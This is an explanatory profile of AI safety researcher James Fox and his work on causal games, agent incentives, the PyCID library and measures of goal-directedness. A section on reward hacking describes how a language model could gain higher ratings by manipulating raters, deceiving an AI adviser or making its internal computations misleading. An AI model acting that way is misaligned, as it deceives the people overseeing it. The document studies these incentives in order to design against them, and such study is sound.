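# James Fox: causal games, agent incentives, and the building of AI safety institutions

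## James Fox's career and the ideas behind his research

James Fox is a computer scientist who works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). His research combines the theory of cause and effect with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. He aims to predict how self-interested agents, human or artificial, respond when someone changes the conditions they act under. Since 2023 he has also helped build institutions for other researchers in the field: a research centre in London, a training programme and, now, a grant programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of science.

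Fox's work as a theorist and his work as an organiser have grown together. He now leads a program that pays for technical safety research, so part of his job is deciding which research is worth having. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Schmidt Sciences and several partners offered up to $10 million in June 2026 for research on AI safety in a "multi-agent world". Fox's doctorate was also about strategic interaction between agents. A theorem about games can be judged by its proof, but the case for a research centre depends on surveys, on where people later found jobs, and on a guess about what those people would have done otherwise.

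### From physics to AI safety

Fox studied Natural Sciences at Christ's College, Cambridge, specialising in physics, and graduated with a BA and an MSci. The Oxford profile *James Fox* also lists two summers with ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and work for several start-ups and for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge centre that studies threats of human extinction.

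At that centre, Fox helped Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher develop a role-playing exercise about the future of AI. The three described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), and it became the tabletop game "Intelligence Rising". In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games played over nearly four years, including 19 with Fox as a facilitator. They concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination between companies or states with strong incentives to compete. The facilitators had designed the game, judged the players' moves and co-written the paper, so the finding is better read as informed experience than as independent evidence about real AI races.

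Fox then took a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, in computer science. Fox's thesis, *Causality and strategic reasoning* (2024), entered the university's archive in October of that year. Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge supervised it at Oxford, and Schmidt Sciences' staff biography, *James Fox*, also lists Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind as a supervisor.

Fox started his institutional work before he completed his thesis. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre that houses small organisations and individual researchers, opened in September 2023. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists him first among six team members and credits all six with a significant part in the founding. As Research Director, he sought money to keep the centre going and to start a research fellowship in *Research Director at the London Initiative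 for Safe AI (LISA)*.

LISA also hosted ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a machine-learning bootcamp of four to five weeks for people entering AI safety. In its report on the fourth round, which ran in September and October 2024, ARENA listed Fox as director and as part of a new team. Chloe Li was the programme lead and designed part of the curriculum. For the fifth round, in April and May 2025, ARENA reported that Fox had moved to an advisory role.

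By February 2026 Fox was a Senior Science Associate at Schmidt Sciences and led its AI Safety Science program. When the program launched, Schmidt Sciences had named Michael Belinsky, a director in its AI and Advanced Computing Institute, to lead it.

### Three kinds of causal question

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduces the ideas behind the research with a small example about hiring. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, using an automated hiring system that has access to the worker's education but not their temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. University lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, since lazy people suffer more from three years of study. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a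 lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

A causal graph of this situation is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each meaning that one variable directly affects another. One arrow runs from temperament to education, and another runs from education to the job offer. No arrow runs from temperament to the offer, because temperament is not an input to the hiring system.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each of which requires more knowledge than the level below it. The lowest is association: what does observing one thing tell us about another? Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working, that 80% of hard workers and 20% of lazy workers go to university, and that the firm hires every graduate and nobody else. Multiplying each variable's probability, given the variables that point to it, yields the probability of any complete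 case:

Pr(temperament, education, offer) = Pr(temperament) × Pr(education | temperament) × Pr(offer | education)

A diagram with probabilities like this is a Bayesian network. Of the graduates the firm sees, 80% are hard-working, so a graduate brings the firm 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 on average.

The middle level is intervention, which means setting a variable from outside the system. Suppose a government picks workers at random and sends them to university, which Pearl writes as do(education = university). The factor Pr(education | temperament) drops out of the formula, since temperament no longer influences who studies, and the other factors stay the same. Half of these graduates are hard-working, the same share as in the population, so a graduate now brings the firm only 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average. This calculation is valid only if the arrows are causal, so that changing a variable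 doesn't affect anything upstream of it, and correlational data cannot in general guarantee that.

At the top level are counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened had something been different, given what did happen. Take one particular worker who skipped university and got no offer. What would the firm have gained if this same worker had gone? Pearl's method has three steps:

1. Use the evidence to update beliefs about the hidden facts. Only 20% of workers who skip university are hard-working.
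2. Make the imagined change, here by setting education to university.
3. Compute the result in the changed model. The firm would have made the offer and gained 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.

So the firm gains 2, 0.5 or −1 from hiring a graduate, depending on which of three similar questions one asks. Counterfactuals in general require a structural causal model, the richest kind of model. In it, each variable is a fixed function of its parents in the graph and a hidden random factor, and these hidden factors keep the same values in the counterfactual case as in the actual one.

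### Decisions, policies and equilibrium

Those calculations treat the workers' habits as given. But the workers choose whether to go to university, and on the figures above some of them choose badly. A lazy worker who skips university ends up with nothing, when a degree would have cost 2 and led to a job worth 5.

Game theory adds choice to the model by making education and the job offer decision variables, which have no probabilities until an agent supplies them. The payoffs become utility variables, one for the worker and one for the firm. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. The worker's policy specifies what to do for each temperament, and the firm's policy specifies what to do for each level of education. A policy may include chance, as when an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions.

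A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its expected total utility by changing only its own policy. If half the workers are hard-working, the hiring game has at least two equilibria. In one, everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Hard workers get 4 and lazy workers get 3, and either would get 0 by not going. The firm makes an average of 0.5 by hiring graduates and would lose an average of 0.5 by rejecting them. In the other, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. This is better for the workers, who all get 5, and no worse for the firm. Game theory alone does not determine which equilibrium will occur. This makes the outcome hard to predict, and the same problem arises whenever one asks causal questions about games.

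Such a game is usually drawn as a tree that branches at every move. The hiring game's tree has seven branching points and eight endings, plus markings to show which points the hiring system cannot tell apart. In the early 2000s Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced a more compact diagram, the multi-agent influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with decision and utility variables added for each agent. In this form the hiring game has five variables: temperament, two decisions and two utilities. If there is no arrow from a variable to a decision, the agent does not know that variable's value when deciding.

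Koller and Milch also wanted an efficient way to solve games, and they noticed that the arrows alone, without any numbers, show which decisions depend on which. They called the firm's rule strategically relevant to the worker's if a change in the firm's rule could mean that the worker's best rule was no longer the best. In the hiring game, the two rules are relevant to each other. The worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires, and the firm's depends on which workers study, because that determines how much a degree reveals about temperament. A diagram in which no agent's own decisions form a loop of this kind always has at least one Nash equilibrium. This condition is weaker than the traditional requirement that agents remember everything they have seen and done.

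### Why neither theory was enough

If we start from the equilibrium in which everybody studies, and a new law requires the firm to offer every applicant a job, how many workers will go to university?

Under Pearl's rule for interventions, setting the offer replaces the last factor in the formula and leaves Pr(education | temperament) unchanged, because education lies upstream of the offer. The rule therefore predicts that everybody still goes to university. This is correct if the law takes the workers by surprise after they have enrolled. It is wrong if they hear of the law beforehand, since a hard worker saves 1 and a lazy worker saves 2 by staying at home with the job guaranteed. In that case the law affects education through the workers' expectations, against the direction of the arrows. A modeller could add a variable for those expectations and write in the reaction by hand, but the model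 would not have derived the reaction from what the workers want.

Koller and Milch's diagrams have the opposite problem. One can write down a new game in which the law applies, solve it, and find that nobody studies, but the diagrams do not justify treating the change as a cause. Hammond and colleagues point out that arrows between variables that are not decisions need not be causal. Suppose the diagram also included the worker's school marks. An arrow from temperament to marks can represent exactly the same probabilities as an arrow from marks to temperament, and the equilibria are the same either way. But if the arrows are read as causal, only the second version implies that raising a pupil's marks would make the pupil hard-working. The diagrams are even less suited to counterfactuals, because they do not separate the fixed functions from the hidden chance.

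A subtler gap is that the game is solved outside the diagram, so the arrows do not show how policies respond to the game. Strategic relevance fills part of this gap by tracking how one decision rule bears on another. It does not cover changes in the share of lazy workers or in the payoffs, such as when a regulator alters a fine or an engineer alters an AI system's reward. It also builds in one particular assumption about how rational the agents are.

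Fox's thesis proposes causal games as the remedy. These are multi-agent influence diagrams with causal arrows and extra variables for the agents' decision rules and the probabilities that govern the rest of the game. *Causality and strategic reasoning* defines predictions, interventions and counterfactuals for these models. It also adapts several ways of ruling out implausible equilibria to influence diagrams, deals with agents that forget, and examines how hard the resulting problems are to compute. Its applications range from the design of safe AI systems to economic policy. Fox is the sole author of the thesis, but its central framework had already appeared in the 2023 paper, which has six authors. Lewis Hammond is the first author, and he and Fox are the corresponding authors.

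## What the proofs about causal games establish

Hammond and colleagues published their framework in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2023. They define a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram in which any policies the agents adopt produce a model that obeys Pearl's rule for interventions. The condition covers every set of policies because the modeller does not know in advance which one the agents will choose.

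This is enough for interventions that the agents don't expect. To cover a law that workers hear about before they enrol, the framework needs a second layer of variables.

### How policies enter the graph

Every variable in the diagram gets a parent called a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule or probabilities that determine its value. In the hiring game, the mechanism of temperament is the share of hard workers, the mechanism of a utility is its table of payoffs, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. Arrows also run into each policy from the mechanisms the agent has reason to consider. Each policy in the hiring game depends on the share of hard workers, that agent's own payoffs and the other agent's policy. So arrows run in both directions between the two policies, which an ordinary causal graph forbids. Ordinary causal models also assume that you can change how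 one variable works without changing how any other works, and strategic agents break that assumption.

A "rationality relation" completes the model. For each setting of the mechanisms that an agent considers, it lists the policies the agent might choose. There may be several, since an agent can be indifferent between them. The usual choice is the best-response relation:

a policy is on agent i's list ⇔ no other policy gives i a higher expected total utility, given the other agents' policies and the probabilities of the game

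A rational outcome is a set of policies that satisfies every agent's relation. When every agent's relation in the hiring game is best response, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

Hammond and colleagues then prove that the graph alone shows which of the extra arrows are necessary. If agents play best responses, a mechanism matters to a decision when it can bear on the agent's later payoffs, given what the agent sees and does, or on what the agent is likely to see. Tracing paths through the graph tests for both. The test rules out an arrow exactly when no choice of numbers could make that mechanism matter, so any arrow it keeps would matter for some choice of numbers, though not necessarily for those in the game at hand.

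### One game, several answers

The firm's payoffs help determine the equilibria of the hiring game. Let h be the share of hard workers among applicants with a given education. Hiring one of these applicants brings the firm 3h − 2(1 − h) on average, and rejecting one brings −h, so hiring is at least as good as rejecting whenever h is 1/3 or more. Since half of all workers are hard-working, this condition leaves the two equilibria already described, in slightly more general form, and a third.

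- **Nobody studies.** Every worker gets 5. The firm may plan to treat graduates in any way at all, since it never meets one.
- **Everybody studies.** Workers get 3.5 on average. The firm may hire non-graduates with a probability of up to 3/5. Above that, a lazy worker would do better by staying at home.
- **Half of the hard workers study, and no lazy ones do.** All graduates are hard-working, so the firm hires them. Exactly 1/3 of non-graduates are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent and can leave the matter to chance. It hires them with probability 4/5. A hard worker then gets 4 either way, and a lazy worker gets 4 by staying at home and only 3 by studying. The average is 4.

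Observing a worker at university rules out the first kind of equilibrium. The worker's expected utility is 3.5 in the second kind and 4 in the third, because only hard workers go to university in the third. The answer to the query is therefore the set {3.5, 4}, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between the two values.

Suppose instead that the state sends every worker to university after both sides have chosen their policies. The firm can then infer nothing about temperament from attendance, and studying lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average. If the firm already hires graduates, the worker expects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. But in the equilibrium where nobody studies, the firm may hire graduates with any probability q, so the worker expects 5q − 1.5. The worker's expected payoff can therefore be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, and Hammond and colleagues list the two endpoints.

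If the state announces compulsory attendance beforehand, the range disappears. The firm knows that half of the graduates will be hard-working, which is above the 1/3 threshold, so it hires them and the worker expects exactly 3.5. The first version of the order is a post-policy intervention, which acts on the education variable itself. The second, announced version is a pre-policy intervention, which acts on the mechanism variable behind education, so it also affects the firm's policy.

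An announced lottery works in the same way. If half of all workers go to university by lot, a degree carries no information, so the firm hires everyone and the worker expects 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the firm had not heard of the lottery and kept rejecting every non-graduate, as it may do when everybody studies, the worker would expect only 1.75. The lottery also shows how observing a policy differs from imposing one. Workers do not choose to study at random in this way in any equilibrium, so the model cannot be used to predict what follows from merely observing them do it. The two types of intervention differ in the information agents have when they choose their policies, not in the order of moves in the game.

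Counterfactuals require further choices, because the hidden factors now include the agents' own coin tosses. If an agent has in effect tossed a coin, answering a counterfactual question requires knowing what the same toss would have led to in other circumstances. The probabilities don't determine this, because infinitely many deterministic functions produce the same probabilities and can give different counterfactual answers. Hammond and colleagues settle this by treating an agent's coin tosses as independent across situations and across policies.

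A second difficulty arises when agents foresee the imagined change. We may have learned something about which equilibrium they actually played, and it is unclear how much of that carries over. One option is to recompute all the policies, and another is to keep every policy that the change could not have affected. The paper uses the first option because it is simpler, acknowledges that it can discard evidence, and provides an algorithm for the second. A counterfactual answer about a game therefore depends partly on convention, even when the graph and the payoffs are not in dispute.

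### Empty threats and trembling hands

The range from −1.5 to 3.5 came from a plan for a situation that never arises in equilibrium. Game theorists have long had ways of testing such idle plans, and Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, adapted two of them to influence diagrams. The 2023 paper illustrates both with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly, at the risk of breaking something, or slowly. Robot two sees only how fast robot one moves. It can patrol and repair any damage, but patrolling uses energy and may block robot one's way. The expected payoffs are:

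| Robot one | Robot two | Payoff to robot one | Payoff to robot two |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | patrols | 2 | 5 |
| quick | does not patrol | 4 | 4 |
| slow | patrols | 1 | 5 |
| slow | does not patrol | 2 | 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols whatever it sees. Neither robot gains by changing only its own policy. Robot two's policy contains an empty threat, because if robot one did move slowly, robot two would get 5 by patrolling and 6 by not patrolling. Subgame perfection removes such threats by requiring the policies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can be solved separately from the rest. Robot two must then patrol only when robot one moves quickly.

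Robot one now gets 2 at either speed, so moving slowly is also part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But suppose robot two occasionally errs, failing to patrol with a small probability ε when robot one is quick and patrolling needlessly with a small probability ε′ when robot one is slow. Robot one then gets 2 + 2ε from moving quickly and 2 − ε′ from moving slowly. Trembling-hand perfection keeps only equilibria that are the limit of equilibria with ever smaller mistakes, so it rules out the equilibrium in which robot one moves slowly.

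In the equilibrium that survives, the robots behave as they did in the first one, with robot one quick and robot two patrolling. The two equilibria differ under intervention. If an engineer slows robot one down after the policies are in place, the first equilibrium predicts pointless patrols and payoffs of 1 and 5, while the refined one predicts no patrols and payoffs of 2 and 6.

Refinement does not always narrow the answer. The hiring game has no smaller subgame, and the firm's plan to reject graduates remains a best response when players make small mistakes, as long as lazy workers enrol by accident much more often than hard workers do. The range therefore remains −1.5 to 3.5. Refinement also does not necessarily favour good outcomes. In a cyber-war example from the 2021 paper, mutual attack and mutual restraint between two governments are both Nash equilibria, but only mutual attack is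 trembling-hand perfect.

### What carries over from game trees

Game theory mostly uses trees to analyze games with several moves, so a theory built on diagrams would be of limited use if the standard results no longer held. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues gave procedures for converting between diagrams and trees, and proved that Nash equilibria and trembling-hand perfect equilibria correspond in both directions. Every subgame of the tree also has a counterpart in the diagram, but the diagram can have subgames with no counterpart in the tree. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is therefore subgame-perfect in the tree, but some subgame-perfect equilibria of the tree are not subgame-perfect in the diagram.

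Suppose that, in a variant of the hiring game, the firm cares only whether a worker has a degree, not about temperament. In a tree, a subgame is a branch that one can cut off without separating points that an agent cannot tell apart. The firm still cannot tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one, so one cannot cut the tree at the firm's decision. In the diagram, there is no longer an arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff, so the firm's decision depends on education alone and one can solve it separately. The diagram therefore exposes the firm's empty threat to turn away graduates it would want to hire, which the tree cannot do.

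Converting a tree into a compact diagram, unlike the reverse, requires extra knowledge from the modeller, because a tree does not show which of its branching points represent the same real-world variable. Diagrams never need more space than trees and can need exponentially less, but trees are clearer for games that end at once on one branch and continue for many moves on another.

### Agents that forget

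Koller and Milch's condition on loops among an agent's own decisions guarantees an equilibrium. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), Fox, MacDermott and colleagues examined games in which agents forget and the condition can fail. In one example, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it, and he loses if his two choices disagree.

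If Bob tosses a separate coin for each choice, he risks contradicting himself, so his best response to anything Alice does is a fixed choice. But Alice can beat any fixed choice, and Bob would then want to switch, so no equilibrium exists. Bob can instead toss one coin at the start and use it for both choices, which game theorists call a mixed policy. With mixed policies, every finite game has an equilibrium.

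A single toss is not always better for the agent, though. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver comes to two identical exits and cannot remember whether they have already passed the first. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. A driver who decides once, at the start, can get at most 1. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 at each junction has an expected payoff of (2/3 × 1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 2/3 × 1) = 4/3.

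Forgetting matters in practice for AI because a designer may have an agent follow the same memoryless rule at every step, and because a team whose members communicate badly acts like one forgetful player. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) adds that it is usually clear what an AI agent will remember, whereas human memory is hard to predict.

The mixed policies that restore equilibrium can take exponentially more numbers to write down. Fox and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can quickly decide in every case whether a game has an equilibrium without mixed policies. They advise keeping to games with few decisions and tree-like graphs.

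### When only some agents know

The 2023 framework lets an intervention be visible to all the agents or to none. Real changes are often visible to only some of them. For example, a worker may have another job offer and a firm may have new hiring quotas, without either knowing about the other's change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to such cases. It reduces every intervention to four basic operations: changing how an ordinary variable gets its value, changing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one.

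Their first theorem is that these four operations are all valid interventions and together can produce any intervention. Completeness is less of an achievement than it sounds, because the proof just adds all the new game's variables, deletes all the old ones and attaches the new rationality relations. The second theorem is more substantial. Whichever agents know about whichever changes, one can order the changes, undoing some where necessary, so that each agent chooses a policy when the game is exactly as that agent believes it to be. An algorithm then works through the sequence, solving the game at each stage and fixing the policies of agents who will learn nothing more.

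Whether a commitment helps a player can depend on whether the other player sees it. Suppose a leader chooses top or bottom, and a follower chooses left or right without seeing the leader's move. The leader does better with top whatever the follower chooses, getting 2 rather than 1 against left and 4 rather than 3 against right. The follower prefers left against top and right against bottom, so the only equilibrium is top and left, which gives the leader 2. If the leader openly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. Openly committing to an even coin toss between top and bottom raises this to 3.5. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still chooses left and the leader gets only 1.

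Mishra and colleagues state that their algorithm always finishes when agents play best responses, reasoning that a Nash equilibrium always exists. Bob's game of matching pennies is a counterexample, so the guarantee needs either the condition on recall or mixed policies.

### How much the theory assumes

All these theorems assume that the graph is correct. If an arrow is missing or points the wrong way, the predictions may be false even though the proofs are valid. Hammond and colleagues fairly reply that their assumptions about the graph are essentially those of any causal model, but they leave learning a game's causal structure from data to future work.

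The framework also assumes that all agents know the payoffs and probabilities of the game. Fox and his coauthors say this assumption can be relaxed, but that doing so adds complications they don't address. The 2024 paper relaxes it in part by letting agents see different versions of the game, but in its examples each agent still reasons as if the others saw the same version it does. In one example, Alice and Bob face the prisoner's dilemma, and only Alice hears that both will go free if both cooperate. She regards mutual cooperation as an equilibrium, although Bob, who has heard nothing, will certainly defect. If she chooses between cooperating and defecting at random, the offer of leniency raises their expected total jail time from 4 years to 4.5.

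Another objection is that the framework assumes agents play best responses. Hammond and colleagues answer that a rationality relation can describe almost any behaviour, including that of agents who settle for a nearly optimal policy or act at random. This makes the framework flexible, but it leaves the user with the hardest empirical question, which is what relation describes a particular AI system. The user must answer it before predicting how the system will react to a new rule, and must also derive a new graphical test if Hammond and colleagues have not already proved one for that relation.

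Even when all these assumptions hold, a query may have many answers. The paper proposes asking what is true in every equilibrium, or reporting the highest and lowest values. Neither method overstates what the model shows, and a regulator could act on a result that holds in every equilibrium. But when attendance unexpectedly becomes compulsory in the hiring game, the bounds are too wide to show whether workers end up better or worse off than if they had stayed at home without a job. Assigning a probability to each equilibrium gives a single number, but the modeller has to justify those probabilities from outside the theory.

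## What worked models and the PyCID library show about incentives

To solve a causal game, a modeller needs payoffs, probabilities and an assumption about how the agents choose. For most real AI systems, nobody has all of these. It is easier to say which variables affect which, and part of Fox's work is about how much one can learn from that alone.

Fox did this work with the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study agents and their incentives and aims to design safe and fair algorithms. The slides for *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), list 13 members, most of them at Oxford, Google DeepMind or Imperial College London. That year the group also published a series of five posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence). The opening post, *Introduction to Towards Causal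 Foundations of Safe AGI*, by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, argues that manipulation, fairness, intention and agency are all causal notions, since each concerns what influences what.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that a causal graph of an agent and its surroundings shows what the agent could benefit from knowing, responding to or controlling, even if nobody understands its inner workings. They call these possible gains incentives, a term that describes the decision problem rather than what goes on inside the agent.

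### Why reward hacking is the safety case

Suppose people rate a language model's summaries and training rewards high ratings. A rater may approve a credible summary that omits the key points. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing the intended task. Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw the situation as a graph in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*. The rater must see the model's behaviour before rating it, so one arrow runs from the behaviour to the rater's state of mind, and another runs from there to the rating. The model can therefore get a higher rating by influencing the rater's state of mind instead of improving the summary.

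They then apply the same analysis to several proposed remedies. One gives the rater a second AI system as an adviser. This leaves the path through the rater in place and adds another through the adviser, so the model could gain by deceiving either. Letting the rater inspect the model's internal computations has a similar result, because the model could gain by making those computations misleading. A penalty for changing people's preferences also leaves the path in place, and it gives the model a reason to stop people from developing new interests of their own.

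A path-specific objective does remove the incentive. The designer computes the model's reward as if its effect on the person's preferences had stayed at some baseline, so the model gains nothing by shifting those preferences or by holding them still. This requires a structural causal model of how the system affects preferences, which is a demanding requirement, and it does not address unintended influence such as echo chambers.

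These analyses give only yes-or-no answers. The graph is the same whether the adviser is excellent or useless, so it cannot show how much harder manipulation has become. The group promised a further post, on systems that learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, but the series ends with reward hacking.

### Four incentives and a library to find them

PyCID (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is a Python library for drawing and analysing influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows and marks which variables are decisions and which are utilities. If the user also adds probabilities and payoffs, the library can find an agent's best policy, compute the effect of an intervention, and find Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in games.

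In the simplest example, an applicant is weak or strong with equal probability, and a prediction program observes which and earns 1 for a correct guess. PyCID returns the policy of guessing the observed type, which has an expected utility of 1. Without the observation, the program would average 1/2, so the value of information is 1/2. Value of information is one of four incentives that PyCID checks for.

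The tests for all four concepts need only the graph's arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues introduced two of the concepts and proved tests for them in *Agent Incentives* (2021), which Fox did not co-write. Some of the tests first delete the arrows into the decision from useless observations. An observation is useless if it gives the agent no further information about its later utility once the agent knows its other observations and its own choice.

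| Incentive | Meaning | Test, for a single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent does better if it sees the variable before deciding | With an arrow added from the variable to the decision, the observation is not useless |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to changes in the variable | In the trimmed graph, arrows lead from the variable to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent would do better if it could set the variable | In the trimmed graph, arrows lead from the variable to the utility |
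| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision affects its utility by way of the variable | Arrows lead from the decision through the variable to the utility |

Fox and colleagues apply the tests to a university's program for predicting applicants' grades. The program takes each applicant's gender and high school as inputs and receives utility for accuracy. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these.

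Gender is a useless observation, so PyCID deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The school is useful, and arrows lead from race to school to prediction, so the graph allows a response incentive on race even though race is not an input to the program. If the incentive is present with the actual numbers, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that for some applicants a different race would have led to a different prediction. If the designer removes the arrow from school to prediction, the response incentive disappears.

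Removing the school solves the problem but leaves gender as the program's only input. In this graph, gender carries no information about grades, so the program can do no better than give everyone the same prediction. A real university would want to replace the school with an input that predicts grades and does not depend on race, but the graph doesn't show whether one exists.

A second example concerns a program that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. It has a rough model of the user's original opinions, and its posts can change them. Controlling the original opinions would help the program, but it has no way to affect them, so they have value of control but no instrumental control incentive. The later opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, which gives the program an instrumental control incentive to shift them. If the designers instead reward the program for the clicks that a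 separately trained model predicts, that path no longer exists. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but doing so no longer increases the program's reward.

Hammond and colleagues also used PyCID to measure how much computing time the diagrams save. They timed a game in which one player wins only if everybody chooses heads, while the others play matching pennies in pairs. In the diagram, each pair forms a subgame that the library can solve separately, but the game tree has no such subgames. With nine players, solving the diagram was roughly a thousand times faster than solving the tree. They designed the game to have separable parts, and they expect similar times for games without them.

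The library remains available but looks dormant. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page offers version 0.8.2. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* dates the latest release to more than two years ago, and that release, by Fox, only tidied the code's type annotations. The last new solving methods are over three years old. The incentive tests cover only one agent making one decision. Fox and colleagues had planned to add incentives in games, but the library still lacks them, although most of Fox's theory is about strategic settings.

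### A ban on penalising loyal customers

Hammond and colleagues used real data to model UK home insurance as a game. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and raised those prices at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, the market's regulator, proposed to ban different prices for new and existing customers. It expected the ban to reduce switching, lower prices for people who renew, and leave customers better off on average.

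The model has two firms and one customer. Each firm names a price, knowing which firm the customer is with but not whether the customer is "savvy" or "inert". The customer then renews, switches or goes without. Figures for 2013–18 put the cost of supplying a policy at £206, its value to a customer at £296, the cost of switching at £38 and the savvy share at 72%. Inert customers never switch. Hammond and colleagues assumed that 60% of customers start with the first firm, and reported these results:

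| | Price to renew | Price to switch | Customers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | £244 | £206 | £52 |
| Ban | £288 at firm one, £250 at firm two | £250 | about £23 |
| Ban, and switching costs nothing | £224 | £224 | £72 |

In the first row, a rival offers new customers a policy at cost, and the current firm can charge up to £38 more before savvy customers leave. Either way the customer gains £52. Under the ban, a firm that cuts its price to win new customers must also cut it for the inert customers it already has, so both firms prefer high prices. Firm one's customers then gain £8 and firm two's gain £46. If every outcome is equally likely, the share of customers who switch falls from 36% to 21.6%. So the regulator was right about switching but wrong about renewal prices and about the average customer, unless it also made switching free.

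However, the prices under the ban are not an equilibrium of the game as described. At £288 and £250, a savvy customer of firm one pays the same whether they stay or switch. If these customers switch, firm one could win them all back by cutting its price by £1. If they stay, firm two is selling only to its own customers, who would pay a total of £326 if they switched, so it could raise its price to £295 without losing any of them. The £224 prices are not an equilibrium either, since at least one firm would gain by undercutting the other by £1. The game probably has to be solved again with firms that randomise their prices. Until then, the last two rows are unreliable even as predictions about this simplified market.

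Hammond and colleagues call their model "highly simplified". It has two firms with equal costs, two types of customer and a single year, and they did not test it against what happened to prices. They also note that in such a small model, applying the ban amounts to solving a slightly different game, so the causal framework adds little. But the case study does show how to turn a regulator's expectations into statements that one can compute. The regulator's own "causal chain" was an informal diagram, too imprecise to reveal a £1 error.

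### Measuring whether a system has a goal

The incentive tests start from an objective that the modeller knows. With a trained system, we may have only its behaviour and want to know whether it is pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

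The calculation compares two predictions of the system's actions. One is a uniformly random guess. The other comes from a family of imaginary agents that pursue the proposed goal with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For one decision, such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for random behaviour and grows as the agent gets closer to optimal. The measure uses whichever β predicts best:

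MEG = average log-probability of the actions under the best goal-seeking model − average log-probability under random choice

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model of its behaviour gives an average log-probability of −0.50 and a coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because β can be negative and the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of possible goals for the one with the highest score.

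MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal beside a cliff while wind blows it off course. Optimal policies scored 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. More policies reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead used a neural network to search for the best-fitting goal, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described it well. With one goal square, the search found only 34.3, less than the true goal's 37.8. The search can get stuck, so its result is a lower bound.

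They also mixed random moves into a policy. With 10% random moves the score for the true goal was 2.4, and with 90% it was 0.008. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 seems steep for an agent that still pursues its goal 90% of the time. It probably happens because MEG's imaginary agents rarely make serious mistakes, while random moves are made without regard to danger, even next to a cliff.

A system's MEG score depends heavily on which variables one measures. Almost any consistent behaviour counts as perfectly goal-directed if those variables are the system's own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that applying MEG to a language model's own text would provide little information. The score can also change when the system is in new situations, and may be impractical to compute in large environments.

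### Goals in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, MEG among them, confuse trying with ability. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may simply have a poor sense of smell and be doing its best. They propose:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

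If 80% is the best the mouse can manage, it now scores 1.

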